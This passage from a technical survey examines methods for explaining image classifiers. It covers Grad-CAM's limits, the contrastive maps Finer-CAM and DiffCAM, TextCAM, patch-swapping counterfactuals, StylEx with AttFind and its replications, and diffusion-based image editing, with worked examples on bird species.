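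A crest is the easiest case, because a viewer who sees a bright patch on it can name the part. The name is still only a good guess, because the classifier may be responding to the crest's colour. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked one such guess in *Finer-CAM*, using CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with annotated attributes. They took the three attributes that best separated one species from its closest lookalike and made a heatmap for each with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. The classifier's own heatmap agreed mainly with the one for the crest.

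With a beak, as in the cuckoo example, there are several properties to choose from, and the guess fails.

### Eye size, bark, lighting and missing parts

*Explaining in Style* compares several kinds of explanation on a classifier that separates lions from cheetahs. The Grad-CAM map doesn't reveal eye size, one of the attributes at issue. The paper counts size and colour among the attributes that are "not spatially localized", which is a little imprecise, since an eye has a definite location that a faithful map could mark. But marking the eye would not single out its size. Size is also relative to the surrounding face, so some of the evidence may lie outside the eye. This single example shows that Grad-CAM can miss eye size, but not how often it does.

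Tree bark is a good example of a spread-out texture, because the useful signs, such as cracks and pores, repeat all over the trunk. In *BarkNet-Lite*, Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 20 tree species of Bangladesh from smartphone photographs of their trunks, with about 96% accuracy. Because the photographs came from only four districts, the network could have learned the background of each site instead of the bark. The Grad-CAM maps fell on the trunk and not on foliage, sky or litter, so a rough location was useful here.

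On 200 test images, the deletion area was 0.298 for Grad-CAM and 0.342 for a random control (smaller is better). The researchers also ran an *insertion test*, which restores pixels to a degraded image, starting with the brightest on the map. A higher score means the probability rises earlier. Grad-CAM scored 0.476 and the control 0.354. Ali and colleagues call the separation modest and attribute it to evidence that spreads across the trunk. That is plausible, because if every patch of bark carries evidence, the network can still recognise the tree after losing the brightest patch. A random order may also be an unusually strong control here, because scattered deletions spoil fine texture everywhere. The small margin therefore neither shows that the maps are unfaithful nor rules it out.

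The network's mistakes are more informative. It misclassified ten photographs of lychee trunks as *Monoon longifolium*, another tree that develops smooth, dark grey-brown bark. In misclassified images, the maps for the true and predicted species highlighted the same patch of bark. Ali and colleagues conclude that the network finds the right region but assigns it to the wrong species. The maps don't show which property of the bark caused the error, and their 7 by 7 grid is too coarse to show a single crack.

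Lighting affects every cell, so a faithful map of a classifier that relies on it would be nearly uniform. Grad-CAM's last step rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, so if all the cells hold values between 2.00 and 2.05, a trivial difference becomes a bright patch on a dark background. Maps of uniform images are also hard to read. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applied a heatmap method to a model that links satellite images with locations. In rainforest the maps highlighted rivers and the edges of water, but in desert they showed little that a person could interpret. Jia and colleagues' small transformer produced maps with a hot spot in the centre even for wafers with defects over almost their whole surface.

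Heatmaps can also fail to show an absent attribute that affects the classification. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's weight by the channel's value, and a channel that responds to yellow beaks has a value of 0 when the beak is black. The channel then adds nothing to the map, even if the lack of yellow is why the network classifies the bird as a black-billed cuckoo. Jia and colleagues included a class of wafers without any defect pattern and, as they expected, the transformer's maps for that class had no coherent structure. But a network can learn a channel that responds to the empty place itself. This may have happened in Birchfield's white-square experiment, where the map usually peaked in the corner even when the square was missing.

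### Explaining a difference between classes

The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala are both blue birds, and the main difference between them is the colour of their wings. On a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, Grad-CAM mostly marks the body, and its map for the Grandala looks almost the same. Neither map need be wrong, since a blue body raises both scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that the fault lies in what Grad-CAM explains and not in how it does so. Their method, Finer-CAM, takes the gradient of $y^c-\gamma y^d$, where $y^c$ is the logit of the target class and $y^d$ that of a similar class. The weight of channel $k$ becomes

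$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison, and $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary Grad-CAM. The method uses the network's weights for the Grandala class and doesn't require a picture of a Grandala.

Suppose a "blue" channel holds 4 in the body's cell and a "wing" channel holds 2 in the wing's cell. The Blue Grosbeak's weights on the two channels are 1.0 and 0.6, and the Grandala's are 0.9 and 0. Grad-CAM gives the body 4.0 and the wing 1.2. With $\gamma=1$, the body falls to 0.4 and the wing stays at 1.2, so the map now peaks on the wing. With the paper's default of $\gamma=0.6$, the body is still brighter, at 1.84. The map explains the actual gap between the two logits only when $\gamma=1$.

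By default, Finer-CAM averages the weights from comparisons with the three most similar classes. The choice of comparison class affects which parts of the image are highlighted. For one yellow bird, Grad-CAM marked the neck and chest, while comparisons with three similar species moved the emphasis to the wing, the head and the back. A background that both classes share also fades from the map. This is correct for the comparison, but someone who wants to know everything that raises the score could miss the background's contribution.

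The main test masks the brightest 5% of pixels and measures the *relative drop*, the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the similar class's probability. Finer-CAM raised it from 0.174 to 0.192 on a collection of 525 bird species and from 0.101 to 0.112 on CUB-200. These gains are small, and the measure is close to what the method optimises, as the paper acknowledges for comparisons with the second most probable class. The ordinary deletion area barely changed (0.079 against 0.076 on the larger collection, and no difference on CUB-200). The share of the map's brightness inside a box around the bird rose from 0.582 to 0.629 on CUB-200, but a box around a whole bird can't show whether the map has found the wing, and the evidence for that is a set of example pictures.

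DiffCAM replaces the second class with a group of reference images. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM* (2025), motivate it with a student who fails a language test despite a good writing score. If the pass mark depends mostly on writing, a gradient method names writing as the most important factor, although this student differs from those who passed mainly in reading. DiffCAM averages each channel over the grid, which gives a list of numbers $z$ for the image and a mean list $\hat\mu$ for the references. It then looks for channel weights that separate the image from the references while keeping the references close together. The solution is

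$$w^*=S_v^{-1}(z-\hat\mu),$$

where $S_v$ measures how the references vary among themselves. If the image differs from the mean by 2 in each of two independent channels, and the references have a variation of 4 in one and 1 in the other, the weights are 0.5 and 2. The map is the sum of the channels with these weights.

DiffCAM's formula doesn't contain the classifier's output or its final weights. This lets it work on networks that have no classes, which the paper presents as an advantage, but it is a serious drawback for explaining a decision. If two classifiers shared the same feature maps but one scored birds by the beak and the other by the tail, DiffCAM would give both the same map for the same references. The map shows how the image's features differ from those of the reference images, whether or not the decision depends on that difference.

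On CUB-200, the researchers compared the marked regions with the parts whose annotated attributes differ between two species. For similar species, DiffCAM had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.17, so most of what it marked was relevant but it missed most of the differing parts. GALORE, an earlier heatmap method for comparing classes, scored 0.60 and 0.16. DiffCAM had a clearer lead on a measure of part overlap, scoring 0.20 against 0.15. All of these scores are based on facts about the birds, some of which a classifier may ignore. On chest X-rays, Li and colleagues measured how well the maps located pneumonia. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.492 for DiffCAM and 0.467 for Grad-CAM.

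Finer-CAM and DiffCAM both narrow down "where", but neither adds anything about "what".

### Adding words to the map

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, try to recover the information that Grad-CAM discards when it adds up the channels. For each channel, their method finds the training images with the highest and the lowest average response and passes both sets through CLIP. A standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, then finds the direction $p_j$ in CLIP's space that best separates the two sets. If $a_j$ is channel $j$'s average response to the image being explained and $w_j^c$ is its heatmap weight for class $c$, the combined description is

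$$T_c=\sum_j w_j^c\,a_j\,p_j.$$

The program picks a few words from a prepared list so that their positions in CLIP's space together come close to $T_c$, and it penalizes choosing words with similar meanings. It can also sort the channels by word and draw one map per word. For an American egret, the words included "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked", each with its own region.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on two classifiers very like P and Q. They trained both on the same frozen features of computer-drawn scenes with red or blue cubes and balls, one to classify shape and the other colour. In the examples they show, the two Grad-CAM maps of a scene are nearly identical. TextCAM's top word was correct on all 100 test images for each classifier, naming a shape for the shape classifier and a colour for the colour classifier. This is direct evidence that the discarded terms can identify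 a property that the map can't. However, the test was easy because there were only six words to choose from and the attributes varied independently.

In another experiment, 90% of the cubes in the training images were blue, 90% of the balls red and 90% of the cylinders yellow, so a shape classifier could use colour as a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues removed the 175 of the network's 2,048 channels that were most useful for telling colours apart. Accuracy on images with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%. TextCAM's words correctly shifted from colour towards shape, while the Grad-CAM maps stayed much the same. We can infer little about TextCAM from the rise in accuracy, because the researchers selected the channels using a separate colour classifier, not TextCAM's words.

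The paper offers only examples for birds, which are harder than coloured blocks. If yellow beaks and yellow eye rings occur together, the images that most activate a channel will contain both, and CLIP may supply the word for either one. The right word also has to be on the list. TextCAM's labels are therefore tentative, and nobody has yet measured how often they are right for a beak.

### Swapping patches between two birds

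Patch-swapping methods get closer to a counterfactual image. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts with a query photograph, which a bird classifier assigns to one species, and a *distractor* photograph, which it assigns to another. The classifier, a VGG-16 network, turns each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of cells. The program tries copying each cell of the distractor's grid over each cell of the query's grid, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 combinations. It keeps the one that most raises the probability of the distractor's species and repeats the search until the prediction flips.

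On CUB-200, changing the classifier's prediction to a second species took 7.4 swaps on average when that species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it had similar attributes. The selected cells lay on the bird 97% of the time. The first cell chosen in the query stayed the same 78% of the time when the distractor photograph was replaced with another of the same species, but only 42% of the time when the distractor species changed, so the explanations depend on which species the query is compared with.

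The method can also identify a feature that is missing from the image. In one example, the network misclassified a Red-winged Blackbird as a Bronzed Cowbird, probably because the red spot on its wing was hardly visible. The best swap copied in a red spot from another blackbird, while a heatmap of the original photograph would have had little of the spot to highlight.

The swap replaces everything in a cell at once, so it cannot separate a beak's colour from its shape or texture. It also changes the network's grid rather than the photograph. The score is exactly what the network computes from the altered grid, but there may be no real image that would produce that grid, and the composite pictures in the paper are only illustrations. Some swaps make no anatomical sense. One replaces a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Overall, the two swapped cells showed the same body part only 20%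 of the time.

*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) added a preference for swaps between matching parts. A second network, trained without labels, estimates how likely two cells are to show the same part, and the search weighs this estimate against the gain in probability. The search also draws on several distractor photographs. On the researchers' own choice of species pairs from CUB-200, the share of swaps between matching parts rose from 8.3% for Goyal's method to 35.3%, and the average number of swaps fell from 5.5 to 3.9.

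Most swaps still exchanged parts that did not match, and the reduction in the number of swaps came from the extra photographs. With a single distractor, the preference for matching parts increased the number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8. The network evidently responds strongly to some swaps that a person would find absurd, so a method that avoids them makes the explanation easier to read by leaving out part of the classifier's behaviour.

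Vandenhende and colleagues also name the attribute that changed. They train simple classifiers for 77 bird-part attributes on the network's features, then express the weights of each species as a combination of the attribute weights. This gives every attribute an importance score in the old cell and in the new one, and they name the attribute of the swapped part whose score rises most. When a swap turns a Sacred Kingfisher into a Stork-billed Kingfisher, the colours of the beak and forehead both change, and the method selects the beak's change from black to red. In another example, a wing's colour and pattern both change, and the method selects the pattern.

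The named attribute distinguished the two species in 74.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% for Goyal's swaps and 46.7% for SCOUT, an earlier method based on heatmaps. Among these repairs, this method gives the most direct answer to "what", but the test measures whether the attribute distinguishes the birds, not whether the classifier uses it. Nobody changed the beak's colour alone to see whether the classifier's score changed. The method also depends on its attribute classifiers, and one wrong prediction led it to recommend adding blue to a forehead.

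Later work has mostly made the search more selective. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for trying every cell in turn, and uses a weighted segmentation of the image to choose where to edit. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, focus on misclassified images. Their program dims the features around one cell at a time and records how far the prediction falls. It replaces the most influential cell with a similar and also influential cell from a set of 20 correctly classified images, and repeats this until the network classifies the image correctly. Comparing the grids before and after yields one map of the regions that supported the wrong class and another of the regions that support the right class.

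On CUB-200 with a ResNet-50, these maps had a deletion score of 10.27% against 18.61% for Grad-CAM, and an insertion score of 43.02% against 36.43%. The gain is much larger than Finer-CAM's, though the papers used different networks and procedures. FG-CAM, another fine-grained heatmap method, did better on insertion with VGG-16, at 39.26% against 34.25%. In one example, a network misclassified a Cactus Wren as a roadrunner. The maps marked the head as the reason for the mistake and the area around the foot as evidence for the wren, but they didn't show which property of the head or the foot mattered.

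## How StylEx learns directions that change a classifier's decision

Swapping a patch replaces a beak's colour, length and texture together. Changing only the colour requires a generator with a separate control for it, and a way to find that control among thousands. StylEx, which a team at Google presented in *Explaining in Style*, trains a generator for one classifier and then searches the generator's controls for the ones that change the classifier's score.

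### Single controls in StyleSpace

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN whose generator first converts a list of random numbers, $z$, into a second list, $w$, with 512 entries. Each layer of the generator then computes its own *style parameters*, which are weighted sums of the entries of $w$ with a constant added. Each style parameter sets the strength of one channel in that layer. StyleSpace is the space of all these parameters, and it has 9,088 dimensions for a generator that produces 1024 by 1024 pixel images.

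Every entry of $w$ affects whole layers of the generator, so changing one entry usually alters several attributes. A StyleSpace coordinate affects only one channel. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) measured how well each kind of code separates attributes in a face generator. They generated 500,000 portraits, scored them with classifiers for attributes such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick, and trained simple predictors to recover the attributes from the codes. The disentanglement score is 1 if every coordinate captures at most one attribute, and the completeness score is 1 if each attribute depends on at most one coordinate.

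| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| $w$ | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| StyleSpace | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Many StyleSpace coordinates are also local. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 coordinates that control feature maps consistently acted on one region, such as the hair or the mouth. Separate coordinates control whether an ear is visible, its shape and whether it has an earring. Changing only a cuckoo's beak would require coordinates like these. Local coordinates were much rarer in a bedroom generator, at 421 of 5,376.

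Some attributes have no coordinate of their own. Wu and colleagues inspected the 30 best candidate coordinates for each of 26 facial attributes by eye, and found at least one match for 16 of the attributes. The other ten included high cheekbones, youth and chubbiness, which tend to be entangled with other attributes.

To rank the candidates, they collected pictures with the attribute and measured how far each picture's coordinates deviate from the average over all generated pictures. The relevance of coordinate $u$ is

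$$\theta_u=\frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u},$$

where $\mu_u$ is the mean deviation among the examples and $\sigma_u$ is its spread. A mean deviation of 2 with a spread of 0.5 gives a relevance of 4, while the same mean with a spread of 2 gives only 1. Between 10 and 30 example pictures are often enough.

This method works well for editing grey hair but poorly for explaining a classifier. If most black-billed cuckoos sat on bare twigs, a coordinate for twigs would rank near the top even for a classifier that used only the beak. DiffCAM has the same limitation. StylEx avoids it by running the classifier on every edited picture.

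### GANalyze and its single direction

An earlier method did use a model's score to find a direction. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, wanted to see what makes a picture memorable. They took a generator $G$ trained on ImageNet and an *assessor* $A$, a network that predicts how memorable an image is, and learned one direction $\theta$ in the generator's code. Leaving out the class label that the generator also receives, the direction minimises

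$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(A(G(z+\alpha\theta))-(A(G(z))+\alpha)\big)^2\Big].$$

The number $\alpha$ is the requested change in the score. If a picture scores 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the edited picture should score 0.7. A score of 0.66 would contribute a squared error of $0.04^2=0.0016$. Training used 400,000 random codes with different values of $\alpha$, so $\theta$ had to work for many kinds of picture.

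The direction raised the score by an average of 0.68 per unit of $\alpha$. In an online memory game, participants also recognised repeated pictures more often when the edit had raised the assessor's memorability score for them.

But as $\alpha$ rose, many properties of the pictures changed together. Objects became larger, rounder and more central, colours became brighter, backgrounds became simpler, and dogs sometimes got more expressive eyes. This suited Goetschalckx and colleagues, who wanted a visual definition of memorability and could then measure the separate factors. Such entangled edits are less suited to explaining one decision, because a cuckoo moved along such a direction might get a black beak, a red eye ring and a background of twigs all at once. GANalyze also works only on pictures that its generator made.

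### Training the generator together with the classifier

StylEx combines four networks. The classifier $C$ is the one to be explained, and its weights stay fixed. An encoder $E$ converts a photograph $x$ into a code $w=E(x)$. The generator $G$ receives this code joined to the classifier's output $C(x)$, computes the style parameters from both, and draws a copy of the photograph:

$$x'=G[E(x),\,C(x)].$$

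A discriminator $D$ learns to tell the copies from real photographs. Training adjusts the encoder, generator and discriminator together, with the overall loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}.$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is large when the discriminator classifies the copy as generated, so minimising it trains the generator to produce realistic pictures. The regularisation term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, which comes from StyleGAN2, favours generators in which steps of equal size in the code change the image by roughly equal amounts.

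The reconstruction loss keeps the copy close to the original in three ways:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\|x'-x\|_1+\text{LPIPS}(x,x')+\|E(x')-E(x)\|_1.$$

The first term sums the absolute differences between pixels. LPIPS compares a pretrained network's responses to the two images, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The last term compares the codes, so that encoding the copy gives nearly the same $w$ as encoding the photograph. According to van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, a replication study, the pixel term has a weight of 1 and the other two 0.1 each.

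The classifier loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ compares the classifier's outputs on the copy and on the original. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}=D_{KL}[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)]=\sum_k p'_k\ln\frac{p'_k}{p_k}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ for the photograph and $p'_k$ is its probability for the copy. Suppose the photograph of a yellow-billed cuckoo has probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 for the two species. A copy with probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14 has a loss of 0.002. If the copy instead has a black beak and its probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, the loss is 1.51.

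The same mistake adds very little to the pixel error. If the beak covers 1% of the picture and everything else is perfect, painting it the wrong colour produces an average pixel error of at most 1% of the brightness range. Getting the shade of the leaves slightly wrong can produce a larger error. The discriminator may not detect the mistake either, because a cuckoo with a black beak looks realistic. A generator trained without the classifier can therefore produce good copies and still leave out the detail that determines the classifier's score, and searching its coordinates would then not find that detail. In the experiments on retinal photographs, a generator trained this way produced only eyes that the classifier labelled healthy.

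Feeding $C(x)$ into the generator serves the same purpose. Each style parameter is a weighted sum of the entries in $w$ and the classifier's output, so the generator can tie particular parameters to the properties that go with a high or low score.

The classifier loss penalises a difference between the classifier's output for the original image and its output for the generated copy. A copy could in principle get the same output from a different detail than the original did, so Lang and Mosseri somewhat overstate the effect of the loss when they write that it guarantees that details important to the classifier will be in the generated image.

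The encoder lets StylEx work on real photographs. Wu and colleagues had found that adjusting the StyleSpace coordinates directly until the picture matched a photograph gave the closest copies, but later edits to those copies produced unnatural artefacts. Fitting codes in the space of $w$ gave better edits but less close copies. They compromised by starting from an encoder's output and refining it for about 50 steps. StylEx instead trains the encoder and generator together from the beginning.

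### Searching the coordinates with AttFind

After training, an algorithm called AttFind looks for the coordinates that most affect the classifier. It works on one class $y$ at a time, starting with images that the classifier assigns to some other class.

1. For each image, raise one coordinate by a fixed amount, generate the edited picture and record how much the logit of $y$ changes. Do the same after lowering the coordinate. Repeat this for every coordinate.
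2. Average the changes over all the images, separately for each coordinate and direction.
3. Set aside any coordinate whose average is positive in both directions.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest remaining average.
5. Remove the images whose logit rose by more than a threshold $t$ under the selected change. Return to step 2 with the remaining images and coordinates, and stop when no images remain or the list has reached its maximum length.

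In this example, a classifier assigns four photographs to the yellow-billed cuckoo, $y$ is the black-billed cuckoo, and $t$ is 1.5. The generator has three unnamed coordinates. A person looking at the edits would find that they control the beak's colour (plus makes it darker), the eye ring's colour (plus makes it yellower) and the sharpness of the whole picture. The table gives the change in the black-billed logit.

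| Image | Beak + | Beak − | Eye ring + | Eye ring − | Sharpness + | Sharpness − |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Sharpening the picture has the largest average effect, 1.8, but blurring it also raises the logit, by 0.7, so AttFind skips this coordinate. It selects a darker beak instead, which has an average effect of 1.6. That change raises the logit of images 1 and 2 by more than 1.5, so AttFind removes those two images.

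Only images 3 and 4 count in the next round. Making the eye ring less yellow now has an average effect of (2.2 + 1.6)/2 = 1.9. Changing sharpness still has a positive effect in both directions. AttFind selects the eye ring, both images pass the threshold, and the search ends with two attributes. When there are thousands of coordinates, removing images also stops the list from filling up with near-copies of the first attribute, because another coordinate that controls beak colour would have little effect on images 3 and 4.

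The sign rule in step 3 excludes coordinates that lack a simple reading like "a darker beak makes the bird more black-billed". It can also exclude a feature the classifier does use. If a classifier recognised one species by its medium-length beak, both lengthening and shortening the beak would raise the other species' logit, so AttFind would discard beak length.

Averaging can also hide features. A coordinate that strongly affects 2% of the images will have a small average effect until the algorithm has removed most of the other images.

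Step 1 takes a lot of computation. With 5,000 coordinates and 250 images, it requires 2.5 million edited pictures, although later rounds can reuse the results. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) searched over eight eigenvectors, directions that each combine many coordinates, instead of searching over individual coordinates. On chest X-rays, this produced comparable counterfactuals in much less time.

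### Explaining one photograph

AttFind's list describes a class in general, but the classifier's decision on a particular image may depend on other attributes. StylEx has two ways to choose attributes for a single image.

The *Independent* strategy changes each attribute on the list separately and shows the ones with the largest effects on this image. In the example, it would rank the beak first for image 1 (3.0 against 0.2) and the eye ring first for image 3 (2.2 against 0.4). *Explaining in Style* applies this strategy to a classifier of perceived age. The five attributes with the largest effects on one face differ from those with the largest average effects over many faces.

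The *Subset* strategy looks for a combination of changes that flips the classification. It starts with the most effective change, then keeps adding whichever change increases the effect most until the class changes. Suppose the classifier favours the yellow-billed species by 2.5 logits on image 3, the edits don't affect the yellow-billed logit, and their effects add up. Changing the eye ring reduces the gap to 0.3 logits, and darkening the beak as well takes the image 0.1 logits past the decision boundary. For one diseased leaf in the paper, three changes each had a small effect on the probability, but together they flipped the classification to healthy.

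Trying every combination of ten attributes would take 1,023 edits, while the Subset strategy needs at most 55. But the strategy can miss two attributes that have an effect only when they change together.

### How many decisions the edits can flip

The researchers tested StylEx on classifiers of animals, faces, leaves and retinal photographs, each at least 95% accurate. For each classifier, they took 1,000 random images and counted how many decisions they could flip by changing up to ten attributes. To separate the two parts of the method, the table includes one version that uses AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier and another that uses the ranking method of Wu and colleagues on a standard generator.

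| Classifier | Full StylEx | AttFind, no classifier in training | Wu and colleagues' ranking, standard generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

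For faces, almost all of the improvement comes from AttFind. Including the classifier in training adds less than one percentage point, because an ordinary face generator already produces moustaches, glasses and grey hair. Including it matters far more for leaves, wild cats and retinas, where the classes differ in smaller details. These results are the best evidence that a generator has to be trained with the classifier when the decision depends on fine details.

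The low figure for cats and dogs suggests a limit on what such edits can explain. Ten changes flipped only a quarter of the images, and it took 40 to flip 94% of them. *Explaining in Style* attributes this to the large visual differences between the two animals, which is plausible, since a classifier can then use many cues at once. But 40 separate changes are too many for a person to take in as an explanation. The individual edits may still be useful as measurements of single attributes, even if no short list accounts for the decision.

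The flip rate also measures only whether a set of changes is enough to alter the classifier's output, so an adversarial change would count as a success. Someone therefore has to check that the edits show recognisable attributes.

### Whether people recognise the attributes

The supplement to *Explaining in Style* lists the names the researchers gave to the top coordinates. For cats and dogs, they include an open mouth, dropped or pointed ears, and the circumference and shape of the eyes. For a classifier trained on CUB-200, the attributes for the Brewer's blackbird are a black belly, black upperparts and a solid wing pattern. Those for the yellow-bellied flycatcher are a grey head, a grey belly and breast, and yellow upperparts. Several of these attributes are sizes, colours or patterns, which even a faithful heatmap does not identify.

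To test whether people could tell the attributes apart, the researchers showed participants animations that switched between an original and an edited image. Two animations on the left demonstrated one attribute. On the right, one animation showed the same attribute on another image, and a second showed a different attribute. Participants had to pick the match, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

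| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' ranking | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 | 0.96 |
| Perceived age | 0.85 | 0.983 |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 0.91 | 0.916 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.65 | 0.933 |

The two methods have nearly equal identification scores on leaves. The attributes from Wu and colleagues' ranking were easy to recognise, but changing ten of them flipped only 14.6% of the images. People can recognise an edit even when it has little to do with the classifier's decision, so neither the identification score nor the flip rate is sufficient alone.

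Another group of participants described each change in one to four words. For all but one StylEx coordinate, the descriptions all shared a word, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates from the other ranking.

In the sample answers, participants often agreed on which part of the image changed but not on how it changed. All six mentioned glasses for one coordinate, but their answers included "eyeglasses become narrow", "bigger glasses" and "glasses become smaller". Participants variously described cats' ears as becoming longer, bigger or puffed up, or as moving. Some of this variation is natural because the animations ran back and forth between two images. Still, a person who learns only that the ears matter has learned little more than a good heatmap would show, and we can't determine whether they learned more by counting shared words.

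The evidence is weakest for the cases most like the two cuckoos. Neither the flip test nor the identification study included the bird classifier, so the only evidence for its attributes is example pictures and the attributes' agreement with the CUB attribute list. The identification study also left out the retinal classifier, which had a flip rate of 100%.

### What the 2022 replications confirmed

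Two groups tried to reproduce StylEx in 2022. The original training code was not available because it depended on Google's internal software, so both groups had to write their own.

Van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt the networks in another programming framework and loaded the published weights for the perceived-age classifier. They ran AttFind on 250 faces and found the same top four attributes as the original team: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. However, the original paper gives a probability of 17% for one face, while both the rebuilt classifier and the original team's notebook gave 39%.

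Their identification study, with 30 participants, gave 0.94 for perceived gender and 0.978 for perceived age, very close to the original results. The age animations came from the original supplement, so the age result confirms how people respond to Google's edits. It doesn't show that an independently trained generator would produce equally clear ones. In the description task, 90% of participants used the word "glasses" for one coordinate, but only 13% mentioned size.

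Training from scratch went less well. Van de Geijn and colleagues trained on handwritten eights and nines at 32 by 32 pixels, and 50,000 steps took about nine hours on one graphics processor. The original team told them that a full StylEx model took about a week on eight. The reconstruction error often stopped falling for long periods, and some runs never recovered. In the successful run that Van de Geijn and colleagues illustrate, the classifier labelled every digit as an eight, so it contributed nothing to the training. They therefore could not test whether training with the classifier improves the coordinates, the claim on which the leaf and retina results depend.

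In *[Re] Explaining in Style*, Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) trained their own models on three datasets at reduced resolution and ran a study with 54 participants. They found that the attributes were distinct, sufficient to flip predictions, and identifiable "to a certain degree". Because their images were smaller and of poorer quality, they caution against comparing their numbers directly with the original results.

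They also found that pictures became less realistic as more attributes changed. They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic sets. This makes the cat and dog result look weaker, because an image with 40 altered attributes may be very different from the photographs the classifier was trained on, and its score may be weak evidence of how the classifier treats real animals.

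Training remains a practical obstacle because StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) raise this objection in *Explaining in Diffusion* and add that a person has to name each attribute, which may take an expert in a field such as medicine. They also point out that StylEx handles single subjects, such as a face or a leaf, but not scenes with several objects.

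## Edits made with diffusion models and feature dictionaries

Newer methods need less training than StylEx because they use a *diffusion model*, a generator that produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. The same diffusion model can be used with many classifiers. But its training doesn't involve the classifier being explained, so the candidate changes have to come from another source. DiffEx takes them from a list of attributes in words, and DiDAE from a dictionary of feature directions.

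### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes photographs with random noise. If $x_0$ is the photograph and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the mixture at step $t$ is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ increases. A network learns to predict the noise in the mixture, usually with the help of a condition $c$, such as a caption. To draw a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and works back through the steps. At each step it uses the network's prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image, $\mu(x_t,c)$, and adds a little fresh noise $n_t$:

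$$x_{t-1}=\mu(x_t,c)+\sigma_t n_t.$$

Editing a given photograph requires *inversion*, which means finding noise from which the model would generate that photograph. The model can then repeat the denoising steps from the same noise with a different condition.

A common technique, DDIM inversion, uses a version of the process that adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the picture, and runs it backwards. Every step introduces a small error. Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023), in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, point out that the result is accurate only with very many steps, such as 1,000. Their own method makes a separate noisy copy of the photograph for each step and then solves the equation above for the noise that leads from one copy to the next:

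$$n_t=\frac{x_{t-1}-\mu(x_t,c)}{\sigma_t}.$$

Suppose a pixel's value should be 0.80 after some step. If $\mu$ is 0.70 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.2, the program stores $n_t=0.5$. Repeating the step with the original caption gives 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80. The stored noise makes up the difference between $\mu$ and the required value, so the reconstruction is exact however poor the network's predictions are. If a new caption lowers $\mu$ to 0.50, the same stored noise gives 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60.

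Exact reconstruction does not guarantee a good edit. When Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues reused the noise from which the model had generated a picture and changed only the caption, the layout changed too. Noise extracted from separately noised copies of the picture is larger and carries more of the picture's structure, so the edit keeps the layout.

Exact inversion removes most of the copying error that affects GAN-based edits. The classifier should give the copy and the photograph nearly equal scores, so almost all of any change in score after editing comes from the edit. Some error can remain in models that work on a compressed version of the image, since compression may lose a small detail such as an eye ring.

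Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *LEDITS++*, made exact inversion fast enough for routine use, at 1.78 seconds per edit compared with 37 seconds for DDIM inversion. At each step, the network predicts the noise once without the edit text $e$ and once with it. The difference between the two predictions indicates how to change the image:

$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{edit}}=\hat\epsilon(x_t)+s\,M\odot\big(\hat\epsilon(x_t,e)-\hat\epsilon(x_t)\big).$$

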